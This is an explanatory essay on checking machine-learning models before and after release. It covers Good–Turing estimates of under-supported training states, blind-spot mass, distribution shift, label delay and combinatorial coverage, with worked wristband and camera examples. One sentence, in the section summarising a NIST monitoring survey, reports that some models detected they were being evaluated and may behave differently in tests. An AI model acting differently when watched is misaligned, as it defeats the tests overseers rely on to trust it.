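# Checking machine-learning models before and after release: training-data coverage and shift monitoring

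## What data is available before and after release

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect inputs together with the right answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses or wrist-sensor readings with the wearer's activity, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers mostly match. After release, the model receives inputs that nobody collected. It may fail on them because it had too few similar examples, or because the world has changed since the data was collected. Coverage checks search the data for gaps, usually before release, and shift monitoring watches incoming data for signs of change. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposed a workflow that estimates the gaps before release and monitors for change afterwards.

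The examples a model learns from are its *training data*. Developers keep other examples, the *held-out test data*, out of training and score the finished model on them. If the model gets 92 of 100 held-out examples right, the natural guess is that it will be right about 92% of the time in use. How accurate that guess is depends on where the examples came from. A *distribution* gives the probability of every possible pair of input and answer. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) defines examples as independent and identically distributed when they all come from one distribution and no example depends statistically on another. Time series often break the second condition, so a thousand consecutive readings from one person's afternoon walk carry much less information than one reading from each of a thousand people.

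A test set that developers split off at random from their own collection also inherits any flaws in that collection. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used donations from university students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Held-out samples from the same two groups would have confirmed the score without showing how well the test worked on real patients.

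*Release* is when real users or equipment begin to depend on the model's answers. A copy that runs on replayed traffic, with nobody acting on its output, has not been released. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws nearly the same line in its publication AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). The report defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", which includes a small pilot. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or a single audit three months in.

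Rao and colleagues, drawing on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops, give several reasons why tests before release are not enough. Most such tests run in controlled environments that lack the variety of real use. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Standard benchmarks leave out the servers, tools and users that a model usually interacts with. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The survey is mainly about generative AI, and its points about varying output and test awareness barely apply to a fixed classifier in a wristband, but the point about controlled environments applies fully. Despite these limits, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring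 Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### Where errors in use come from

Suppose that developers sort all possible inputs into kinds, or *states*, using factors they think matter, such as activity, sensor position or lighting. Their choice of factors, and of how finely to divide them, is the *state definition*. Whatever they choose, the model's error in use is a weighted average:

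error in use = Σₓ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is the share of inputs that belong to kind x, e(x) is the share of those that the model gets wrong, and the sum runs over all kinds. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses the same average, with a general loss in place of the error rate. Pal and colleagues use the average with only two kinds of input, those with enough training examples and those with too few. Blind-spot mass is the share of inputs with too few.

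In this invented example of how the average error rate can rise, a wristband labels every few seconds of movement as rest, walking or exercise. Its training data included thousands of examples of sitting and ordinary walking, a fair number of stair climbs, and four examples of someone walking behind a pushchair with the wrist nearly still. Each cell gives the share of inputs times the error rate.

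| Kind of input | At release | More wearers push pushchairs | Stairs now count as exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, ordinary walking | 80% × 5% = 4.0% | 60% × 5% = 3.0% | 80% × 5% = 4.0% |
| Climbing stairs | 15% × 10% = 1.5% | 15% × 10% = 1.5% | 15% × 90% = 13.5% |
| Walking behind a pushchair | 5% × 60% = 3.0% | 25% × 60% = 15.0% | 5% × 60% = 3.0% |
| Error in use | 8.5% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

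At release, pushchairs account for one input in twenty and more than a third of the errors. The model had too few examples of them to learn from; the world has not changed. Careful sampling does not fix this. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical data set for adults in which pregnant people might make up 5% of the target population. Even a perfect random sample contains few of them, so the model is likely to be less reliable for that group.

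The other two columns show *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data in use. In the middle column, the wristband has become popular with new parents. This is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. An extreme example is a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used to classify cartoons.

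In the last column, the manufacturer has reclassified stair climbing from walking to exercise. The model still labels it "walking" nine times out of ten, and those labels are now wrong. This is *concept drift*, a change in the right answer for the same input. A new medical guideline can also cause concept drift for a diagnostic model.

*Label shift* occurs when the answers change in frequency but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter but produces the same symptoms. Label shift usually changes both factors in the formula. The input frequencies change because more patients have coughs and fevers, and the model's error on those inputs can change because a given cough with fever is more likely to be flu in January than in July.

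How finely the developers divide the inputs affects which factor appears to change. If they had put ordinary walking, sitting and pushchairs into one category, its share would have been 85% both at release and after the new parents arrived, but its error rate would have risen from about 8% to about 21%. Somebody watching the error rate might have concluded that the right answers had changed, when only the mix of inputs within the category had changed.

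Cai and colleagues use a related breakdown to explain a measured fall in performance. In their example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment from demographic data was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people for whom the model was already inaccurate, in which case the old data can be reweighted. People with the same demographics may have different chances of a job in Maryland, which would call for new labels or better variables. Or Maryland may have groups that were rare or absent in West Virginia, which would need to be surveyed. But the breakdown only explains a difference in performance between two populations. If Maryland were identical to West Virginia, every term would be zero, even if the model did badly in both states on a group that was scarce in the training data from the start.

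A small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop for some groups. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically overall, but accuracy could fall enough within some group of patients to harm them.

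### Waiting for the right answers

The wristband's two bad outcomes differ by just one percentage point, but only the pushchairs can be detected in the incoming data. When the rule for stairs changes, the sensor readings stay the same. The textbook chapter gives a more extreme example, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures don't change, so nobody could detect the swap from them alone. Detecting this kind of change requires *labels*, the right answers for inputs the model has already handled.

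The labels that show whether a model's predictions were right tend to come late. *Label delay* is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. A bank that scores a card payment today may learn that it was fraudulent only when the customer complains next month. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the usual delay at days or weeks for card fraud and at months or years for many clinical outcomes. At financial institutions, which must also validate any change to their software, six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

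*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the effect of delayed labels on an alarm set to go off when precision, the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right, dropped by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after performance began to decline. With a one-week delay it was several steps behind, and with a one-month delay it never went off. This last result partly reflects the short run, since the simulation lasted only 20 steps and a month took up 18 of them. Still, a model would have been making bad predictions through all of those steps.

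Some labels never arrive, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classes as infinite delay. The missing labels are often a biased selection, which is a worse problem than a long wait. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that in lending, only accepted applicants go on to repay or default, so the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) gives the example of a high-risk warning that prompts an intervention. If the harm does not then occur, nobody knows whether the warning was wrong or the intervention worked.

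### Which data each check needs

Checks on a model draw on five sorts of data, and each sort informs a different part of the formula.

| Data | What a check can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How many examples each kind of input has, and so where errors are likely | Any independent view of the inputs met in use |
| Labelled held-out data | The error rate, overall and for the commoner kinds | Enough examples of rare kinds to measure their error well |
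| A written description of intended conditions | Which kinds of input ought to be in the data at all | How often each will occur, unless somebody estimates it |
| Unlabelled deployment inputs | How often each kind occurs in use | The right answers |
| Deployment outcomes | The error rate in use, including errors from concept drift | Labels that are late, partial or never arrive |

The data in the last two rows of this table can sometimes be collected before release as well as after it. For example, a hospital can gather a month of its own patient records before it switches on a model it has bought, and test for shift between those records and the vendor's training data. If the records include diagnoses, it can also measure error. In the employment example, there was enough labelled data from Maryland to evaluate the model, though too little to train a new one, and that evaluation could be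 done before release. Pal and colleagues contrast shift detection, which needs a sample of deployment observations, with blind-spot mass, which developers can compute entirely before deployment. They are right about the data each method uses, but their contrast comes close to implying that shift detection must wait until after release.

A coverage estimate computed before release describes deployment only as far as the data resembles deployment. Pal and colleagues assume that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the data the model will receive in use. The blood-test startup could have counted its samples carefully and still learned only about university students.

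Some deployment data cannot be collected before release because it results from the model's use. In another of the textbook's examples, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and begins to lend on that basis. Applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without having become more creditworthy. Even the most recent applications from before the release would not show this change.

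### Three meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" names three unrelated quantities in this literature, all of which can apply to one model.

For a model that may decline to answer, "coverage" means the share of inputs it answers, as in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). "Answer rate" is a clearer name. A model can usually lower its error on the inputs it answers by answering fewer.

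Coverage has another meaning in conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The model returns a set of candidate answers, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that this probability is guaranteed to be at least a level chosen in advance, such as 90%, if the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hold at 90% even if the sets always miss the true answer for one kind of input that makes up 5% of the total, as long as they contain it about 95% of the time for the rest.

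*Data coverage*, or simply coverage, is how well the training data represents the inputs or conditions that the model is meant for. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) defines a data set as covering a group, such as white men, if at least τ of its examples belong to that group, where τ is a threshold such as 50. Even if the wristband answered 99% of the time and returned sets that contained the right activity for 95% of inputs, its training data would still be 46 examples short of a threshold of 50 for pushchairs.

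## Estimating the share of inputs with too few training examples

The wristband's developers can look up pushchairs, find four training examples and decide whether four is enough. But they also need to know how often wearers will do something that appears nowhere in the training data, which they can't find by counting examples. They can estimate this frequency with Good–Turing estimation, which uses the states that appeared only once or twice. If a data set has many of these, it probably lacks many others that are just as rare.

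A state's *training support* is the number of training examples that fall in it. A state is *under-supported* if its training support is below the *support threshold* τ, which the developers choose. *Blind-spot mass* is the probability that the next input falls in an under-supported state. When τ = 1, only states with no training examples are under-supported, and statisticians call the blind-spot mass the *missing mass*.

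### Leaving out one example at a time

Suppose that a data set holds 1,000 examples, each drawn independently from the conditions in which the model will work.

| Times seen | Number of states | Examples in those states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 450 | 2 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 1,000 |

In the usual notation, f_r is the number of states seen exactly r times, so f₁ = 40, f₂ = 15 and f₃ = 10.

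Now take one example out and treat it as the next input. Its state looks new only if none of the other 999 examples shares it, which means that the state had exactly one example to begin with. Doing this for every example in turn gives 40 that look new. The estimated missing mass is therefore

f₁ / n = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains that the estimate works because the examples are independent and come from one distribution, so any of them can be treated as a new input. The estimate is very slightly too high on average, because 999 examples leave a little more unseen than 1,000 do.

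The same step works for any threshold. The removed example falls in an under-supported state if fewer than τ of the remaining examples share its state, which means that the full data set had τ or fewer. Adding up the examples in all such states gives

estimated blind-spot mass = (1·f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + τ·f_τ) / n

At τ = 3, the estimate is (40 + 30 + 30) / 1,000, or 10%. The sum includes states with exactly three examples, even though they meet the threshold, because removing one example leaves only two.

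The 10% breaks down into 4% for states never seen, 3% for states seen once and 3% for states seen twice. The states seen once make up 4% of the data, but their estimated probability is 3% because some of them appeared by luck while equally rare states did not.

I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma cipher. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it worked, but Good later forgot the details and justified the formula differently in the 1953 paper. Ecologists have since applied it to species and linguists to words. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, where the "states" are the different answers a model gives when asked the same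 question repeatedly. The missing mass helps to estimate the chance that the right answer has not come up yet.

### The margin of error

The estimate's error is bounded for any distribution of states, even one with infinitely many. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) showed that when the number of examples, n, is large, the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 1,000 examples, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points. The paper also cites a proof that the bias, the average error over many data sets, is at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 examples.

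The counts themselves usually give a tighter range. One of the 95% confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

f₁/n ± 1.96 · √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

For the example this is 4% ± 1.6 points. The corresponding calculation for τ = 3 gives roughly 10% ± 2 points.

If no state appeared exactly once or twice, this interval shrinks to the single value zero, which understates the uncertainty. Chang and colleagues switch to a Poisson interval when the square root in the formula is below 2. For a data set of 1,000 examples in which no state appears exactly once, the Poisson interval runs from zero to about 0.37%. In their simulations with equally likely states, the switching rule captured the true value more reliably than either interval alone.

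An error of one or two percentage points matters far more when the missing mass is tiny than when it is 10%. If the true value were 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no state seen only once, and the estimate would be zero. Occasionally it would contain one, and the estimate would be 0.1%, ten times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that nobody can guarantee a small *relative* error without assumptions about the distribution. A developer will therefore learn little from 1,000 examples about something that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

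Higher thresholds also make the estimate noisier. For independent examples, Pananjady and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a constant times τ/n. Earlier results implied that the error grew with the threshold at a rate closer to τ^2.5. They don't give a value for the constant, so the bound can't be used to compute an interval, but it suggests that moderate thresholds are safe with a few thousand independent examples.

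### How many new states more data would reveal

A missing mass of 4% could consist of 40 states with a probability of 0.1% each or 4,000 states with a probability of 0.001% each. Further collection would soon find most of the 40, but few of the 4,000. The number of missing states can also be a very poor guide to their combined probability. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated 1,000 draws from 1,000 possible outcomes with very unequal probabilities. The draws missed 859 outcomes, which had a combined probability of only 4.67%.

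The problem of predicting new states goes back to butterflies. As Eriksson (2026) recounts in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in British Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find. Good and Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). If the new sample is a times the size of the old one, their formula predicts

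new states = a·f₁ − a²·f₂ + a³·f₃ − …

For 500 more examples, a is 0.5 and the prediction is between 17 and 18 new states. For 1,000 more, a is 1 and the prediction is 40 − 15 + 10 − 2 = 33. The final 2 comes from the two common states, which each subtract one because 450 is even. Eriksson also gives a prediction interval for large samples. When a is 1, its half-width is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the states already seen and the new states predicted. Here that is 1.96 · √(67 + 33), or about 20, so the developers could expect between 13 and 53 new states. For up to a doubling of the data, no other method could do much better in the worst case, since its mean squared error would be at least half that of Good–Toulmin.

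The formula breaks down when the sample more than doubles. At a = 2, the two common states each contribute −2⁴⁵⁰, so the predicted number of new states is about −6 × 10¹³⁵. Statisticians have built versions that damp the later terms, but these work only up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. Predicting further requires an assumption about how the probabilities of rare states decrease.

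A new state also remains a blind spot when it first appears. Most of the 33 would have only one or two examples each, so they would still be under-supported at τ = 3.

### Runs of similar examples

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent examples, which sensor data rarely provides. If one wearer pushes a pushchair for three minutes, the wristband records 36 five-second windows of it. Removing any one window leaves 35 others, so the state looks well supported, although the developers have seen only one person do it on one afternoon. Rare activities recorded in long runs almost never appear as states seen once, which makes the estimate too low.

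The estimate can be far too low. Pananjady and colleagues analysed a sequence in which each example usually repeats the previous state and otherwise draws one from a very large set of equally likely states. If at most a quarter of the steps draw from that set, the true missing mass averages at least 75%, but the estimate averages no more than 25%. A longer sequence doesn't help if the number of possible states grows with it.

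Their remedy is to leave out an example's neighbours as well, so that an example counts as new if its state appears nowhere outside a window around it. In a simulation where half the steps repeated the previous state, the error shrank as the data grew with a window of eight but not with a window of four. The window has to be longer than the dependence between steps lasts, and they suggest choosing it by comparing the start of the sequence with the end. The remedy isn't always needed. On passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, with words as states, every window they tried performed about equally well.

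Another option is to count in larger units. Eriksson argues that for butterflies the independent unit is plausibly a day of trapping, because members of a species cluster together. For wristband data, it might be the wearer. A state would then have a support of five if five different people had been recorded in it, however many windows each supplied. Eriksson shows that Good–Toulmin still works on such grouped data if no group contains too many states, but a reliable interval for strongly dependent groups remains an open problem.

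### The blind-spot mass experiments

Pal and colleagues adapted these methods for deployment by extending missing mass with the threshold τ and treating a model's operating conditions as the "species". For a wristband, they define a state as a combination of the activity, the wearer's build and age, the sensor's position, the environment and the context, such as whether the wearer is at a table.

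A weighted version of blind-spot mass accounts for some gaps mattering more than others. It gives each state x a risk weight w(x) and adds up p(x) · w(x) over the under-supported states. In the paper's illustration, the states are activities and τ is 150. Walking has 307 windows, so it contributes nothing. Climbing stairs has 134 windows, 8.0% of the data, and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.048. Falling forwards has 122 windows, 7.3% of the data, and a weight of 1.0, so it contributes 0.073 and would take priority over stairs when collecting more data. The weights are invented, and the total is an expected loss rather than a probability. The ranking also can't include states that nobody has seen, because they haven't been identified.

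Their experiments used three data sets:

- 1,674 windows of wrist-sensor data with 12 activities, collected with an industry partner
- 1,533 windows with 14 activities from PAMAP2, a public set of recordings from body-worn sensors
- 275 hospital admissions from a small public sample of MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records

On PAMAP2, blind-spot mass rose over the same range of thresholds as the state definition became finer. Using the activity alone gave 14 states. Splitting each activity into six bins by the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and splitting again by three levels of rotational energy gave 78.

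For their main comparison, Pal and colleagues divided the wrist data into narrower tilt bins and finer levels of energy and rotation speed. In the hospital data, they defined the state as the first four characters of the patient's main diagnosis code. At τ = 5, blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both datasets. Pal and colleagues conclude that large blind spots are a general property of machine-learning deployment, and that practitioners in other fields should expect similar curves once they define states realistically.

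### Observed frequencies in place of Good–Turing

The paper's abstract presents these figures as Good–Turing estimates. Its method section describes a simpler calculation, in which Pal and colleagues set the probability of each state equal to its share of the data and add up the shares of the states with fewer than τ examples. That sum stops at (τ − 1)·f_(τ−1), so it equals the Good–Turing estimate for a threshold one lower. For the 1,000 examples above, the two calculations give:

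| Threshold τ | Observed frequencies | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |

At τ = 1, the observed frequencies always give an estimate of zero, because a state that never appeared has an observed share of zero. Good–Turing was designed to estimate the total probability of these unseen states. In PAMAP2, for instance, 14 activities, six tilt bins and three energy levels make 252 possible combinations, of which 174 never occurred. Some of those are surely impossible or nearly so, like lying down while spinning fast, but the observed frequencies give all 174 a probability of zero.

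At τ = 5 the slip makes little difference to the hospital result. A figure of 0.949 means 261 of the 275 admissions fell in under-supported states. The other 14 must belong to one or two diagnosis codes, since each of those codes has at least five admissions. If one code has exactly five, the Good–Turing figure is 266 out of 275, or 0.967; otherwise it stays at 0.949. The correction for the wrist data depends on how many states had exactly five windows, which Pal and colleagues do not report.

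### Finer states and the matching 0.949

Splitting a state in two leaves each part with no more examples than the original. The parts of an under-supported state are therefore also under-supported, and some states that had enough examples are split into parts that don't. The blind-spot mass will be zero in any reasonably large data set if a developer puts everything into one state, and 100% at any threshold above one if the states are so narrow that no two examples share one.

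In the wrist data, the estimated share depends heavily on how finely the states are defined. With the 12 activities as states and τ = 5, under-supported states could hold at most four windows each, or 48 in total, which is 2.9% of the data. The finer definition gave 94.9% for the same windows, which would require at least 397 under-supported states, an average of 33 per activity. Pal and colleagues say the finer bins are meant to imitate the variety of real use, but they don't give the number of bins or test whether the model behaves differently across them.

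The hospital figure depends on diagnosis coding, repeat visits and sample size. MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, and Pal and colleagues do not mention converting between them. Without conversion, one disease can count as two states, which raises the blind-spot mass. Repeat visits probably lower it. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a sample of only 100 patients, so many of the 275 admissions are return visits, perhaps often for the same illness. With ten times as many admissions from the same hospital, many more diagnoses would reach the threshold of five under the same definition.

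Almost any data set will give a figure near 95% at some level of detail, and the sensor result would probably have been different with another number of tilt bins, so the match at 0.949 is not evidence of a shared constant. It does show that a fairly natural definition of states can leave most of a small data set under-supported, which is a useful warning to someone with 275 examples and hundreds of possible diagnoses.

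Blind-spot mass is more informative when the definition of states stays fixed and something else changes. If developers define the states before looking at the results, they can see whether collecting more data lowers the figure. The definition should separate conditions in which the model is likely to perform differently and ignore distinctions that don't affect its performance.

Developers can also estimate this share without defining states by hand. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good–Turing to data with a measure of distance between examples. The left-out example counts as new if no other example lies within a chosen radius of it. This avoids arbitrary borders that can put two nearly identical windows in different states. However, the estimate now depends on the radius instead of the state definition, and a smaller radius can raise the estimate but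 never lower it.

### Whose frequencies the estimate describes

The PAMAP2 result has two further weaknesses as a description of real use. First, Pal and colleagues took a five-second window every 2.5 seconds, so each window shares half its readings with the next, and the 1,533 windows cover little more than an hour of movement. Second, the windows came from just two people. Leaving out one window at a time provides almost no information about a third person's movements, even though the state was supposed to include differences between users.

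The recordings also don't show how often people do each activity in daily life. Reiss (2012), in *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring*, explains that all nine participants followed a set protocol of 12 activities, with some optional extras. The share of windows spent on each activity therefore reflects the researchers' schedule. The problem is more obvious in the wrist data, where forward and backward falls make up 244 of the 1,674 windows, or about one in seven. Recording many falls makes sense for training a fall detector, but it makes no sense to use their share of the recordings as the probability of a fall.

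The hospital sample is closer to what the method requires. Its records come from routine care at one medical centre, and Johnson and colleagues chose patients effectively at random from those treated in certain years. If the analysis accounts for repeat visits, the sample can be used to estimate the share for that hospital in those years. A hospital with other specialties would need its own sample.

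Deliberate collection can also make the estimate too low. If the wristband's developers recorded 50 independent examples of each activity on a list, none would appear only once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero even if the list left out pushing a pushchair.

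## Checking training data against a list of intended conditions

Comparing the training data with a written description of intended use can sometimes reveal a gap that Good–Turing estimation cannot, such as an activity the wristband's developers left off their recording list. If the description says that users' hands may be free, carrying something, holding a rail or pushing something, the developers can look for recordings of each and find that they have none of pushing. They can do this without a representative sample or any data from deployment, but only if someone thought to include pushing in the description.

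### Counting combinations of conditions

Checking the conditions one at a time is not enough, because some failures occur only when two or three of them combine. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A data set could contain thousands of pictures of white trucks and thousands of bright skies, but none of the two together.

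Requiring every full combination soon becomes impractical. Ten factors with four values each have 1,048,576 full combinations, but only 720 pairs. Software testers face the same problem and usually test small combinations. According to Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, earlier studies traced most software faults to interactions between two, three or four components. *t-way combinatorial coverage* applies the idea to data:

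CCₜ = t-way combinations that appear in the data / all valid t-way combinations

Suppose that a company is training a driver-assistance camera for three kinds of weather, two light levels and two road types. That makes 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 pairs and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 triples. Its training images come from five kinds of drive:

| Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Motorway |
| Clear | Night | City |
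| Rain | Day | City |
| Rain | Night | Motorway |
| Snow | Day | Motorway |

These drives cover 14 of the 16 pairs (88%), missing only snow at night and snow in the city, but they cover just 5 of the 12 triples (42%). Adding drives through a snowy city at night would bring pair coverage to 100%. The data would still contain no city driving on a clear day, which may be the most common condition.

The score also depends on how the company divides its factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests for models that answer questions about pictures. If the company combined weather and light into a single factor with six values, the only pairs would be the 12 combinations of that factor with road type, and pair coverage would fall from 88% to 42% with the same images.

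Developers also have to decide which combinations are valid. In PAMAP2, for instance, three-way coverage is 31% if every combination counts as valid, and higher if physically impossible ones are excluded. It's safer to exclude those before measuring coverage, when nobody knows which exclusions would raise the score.

A combination of conditions counts as covered once the training data contains a single example of it. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time, but a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination appeared in the training data. In their pilot study, which used one public data set and several classical algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and more data did not always remove the effect. Developers can require more than one example,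 but these results give no basis for choosing a particular number.

### Comparing the training data with a target

Many valid combinations may never occur where the model will work. *Set-difference coverage*, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced, compares the training data S with a target data set T instead of with every possible combination:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = t-way combinations in T but not in S / t-way combinations in T

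Despite the name, a high value is bad. Zero means the training data contains every combination in the target, and one means it contains none of them.

Suppose the camera company makes two trial drives in a new city, one on a clear day and one on a snowy night. The images contain six pairs of conditions. Two of these, snow at night and snow in the city, are absent from the training data, so the set difference is 2/6, or 33%. In the opposite direction, 10 of the 14 training pairs, or 71%, are absent from the trial drives, mostly because the trial was so short.

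In the measure's best-known example, an aircraft-detection model trained on about 22,000 images of Southern California did significantly worse on about 10,000 images of Northern California (*Certification in Operational Environments*, 2020). *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports no drop when a model was trained on the Northern images and tested on the Southern ones. The Northern images contained 10% more of the pairs found in the Southern images than vice versa. This wider range of pairs may explain why the smaller data set transferred better, but this is one comparison between two regions, which could differ in ways that nobody recorded.

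### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a more controlled test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region in a map learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and approximately rebuilds the image from them.

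| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training | Accuracy on images with every pair covered | Accuracy on images with a pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

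The third column gives the share of *training* pairs absent from the new images. Accuracy fell steadily as this share rose, and Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. A developer worried about gaps in the training data would instead look at the fourth column, which was 7% both at 15°, where the model was 95% accurate, and at 75°, where it was 20% accurate.

Sorting individual images by coverage worked better. At every angle, the model did much worse on images with at least one pair missing from the training data. But at 90°, it also misclassified 79% of the fully covered images, because the factors were too crude to describe most of what the rotation had changed. Without the autoencoder's regions, coverage and error had no correlation, since rotating a digit doesn't change its loops or brightness.

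Cody and Freeman tried the measure on six public data sets of 178 to 3,810 examples, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each data set, then compared the set difference for test examples the classifier got right with that for examples it got wrong. The two differed in every case except one classifier on the yeast data.

Group size could explain much of this. A classifier that is 90% accurate gets nine times as many examples right as wrong, so the misclassified group will contain fewer of the training combinations even if the errors are random. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations absent from each group, which is the direction of comparison most affected by group size. The difference between the groups also grew with accuracy, as it would if size were the cause.

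The results also varied between data sets. Cody and Freeman tried to reduce this variation with *metric learning*, which transforms the inputs so that examples of different classes lie further apart, before counting combinations two, three or four at a time. The gap between right and wrong answers widened in 10 of 18 cases, stayed about the same in five and narrowed in three, all on the rice data. They learned the transformation from all the labelled examples, including the test examples, which isn't possible for inputs that have yet to arrive. Before relying on set-difference coverage, developers should therefore check on their own held-out data whether examples with missing combinations have a higher error rate.

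A more direct way to find out which factors matter is to retrain the model without one combination of them at a time. Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure that does this while keeping the amount of training data the same, then compares the model's performance on test images with and without the missing combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were right and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found. The maximum angle of the satellite's view affected neither, so the developers could drop it from their list. However, the procedure requires training a new model for every combination, and it can only test factors that somebody has recorded.

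The evidence is mixed on whether collecting the missing combinations improves a model. In one study that Lanus and Freeman cite, adding a few target images chosen by set difference raised accuracy more than adding the same number at random. With the rotated digits, further training on only the uncovered images did not improve the model, and mixing them into a random sample made the result worse. Sampling more widely from the regions around the uncovered images helped. Covering a missing condition probably requires ordinary examples of it as well as the most unusual ones.

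### Searching a table for gaps

Developers can't tell from a coverage percentage which data to collect. For a table of categories, they can search for patterns that have fewer examples than a minimum they choose. The search can start with broad patterns, such as "snow", and narrow them one factor at a time. If "snow at night" has too few examples, every narrower pattern within it does too, so the search reports "snow at night" and stops narrowing it. In the camera example, where seven triples are missing, the search would report six patterns: snow at night, snow in the city, and four triples with clear or rainy weather.

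Numbers such as age have no natural borders between categories. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) therefore count neighbours rather than divide values into bins. A point is covered if at least k training examples lie within a distance ρ of it. Their algorithm finds the exact borders of the uncovered region for two attributes, and estimates the region by testing random points when there are more. In an experiment on Danish road data, a method that used bins labelled more than 58% of the uncovered points as covered, whatever the number of bins.

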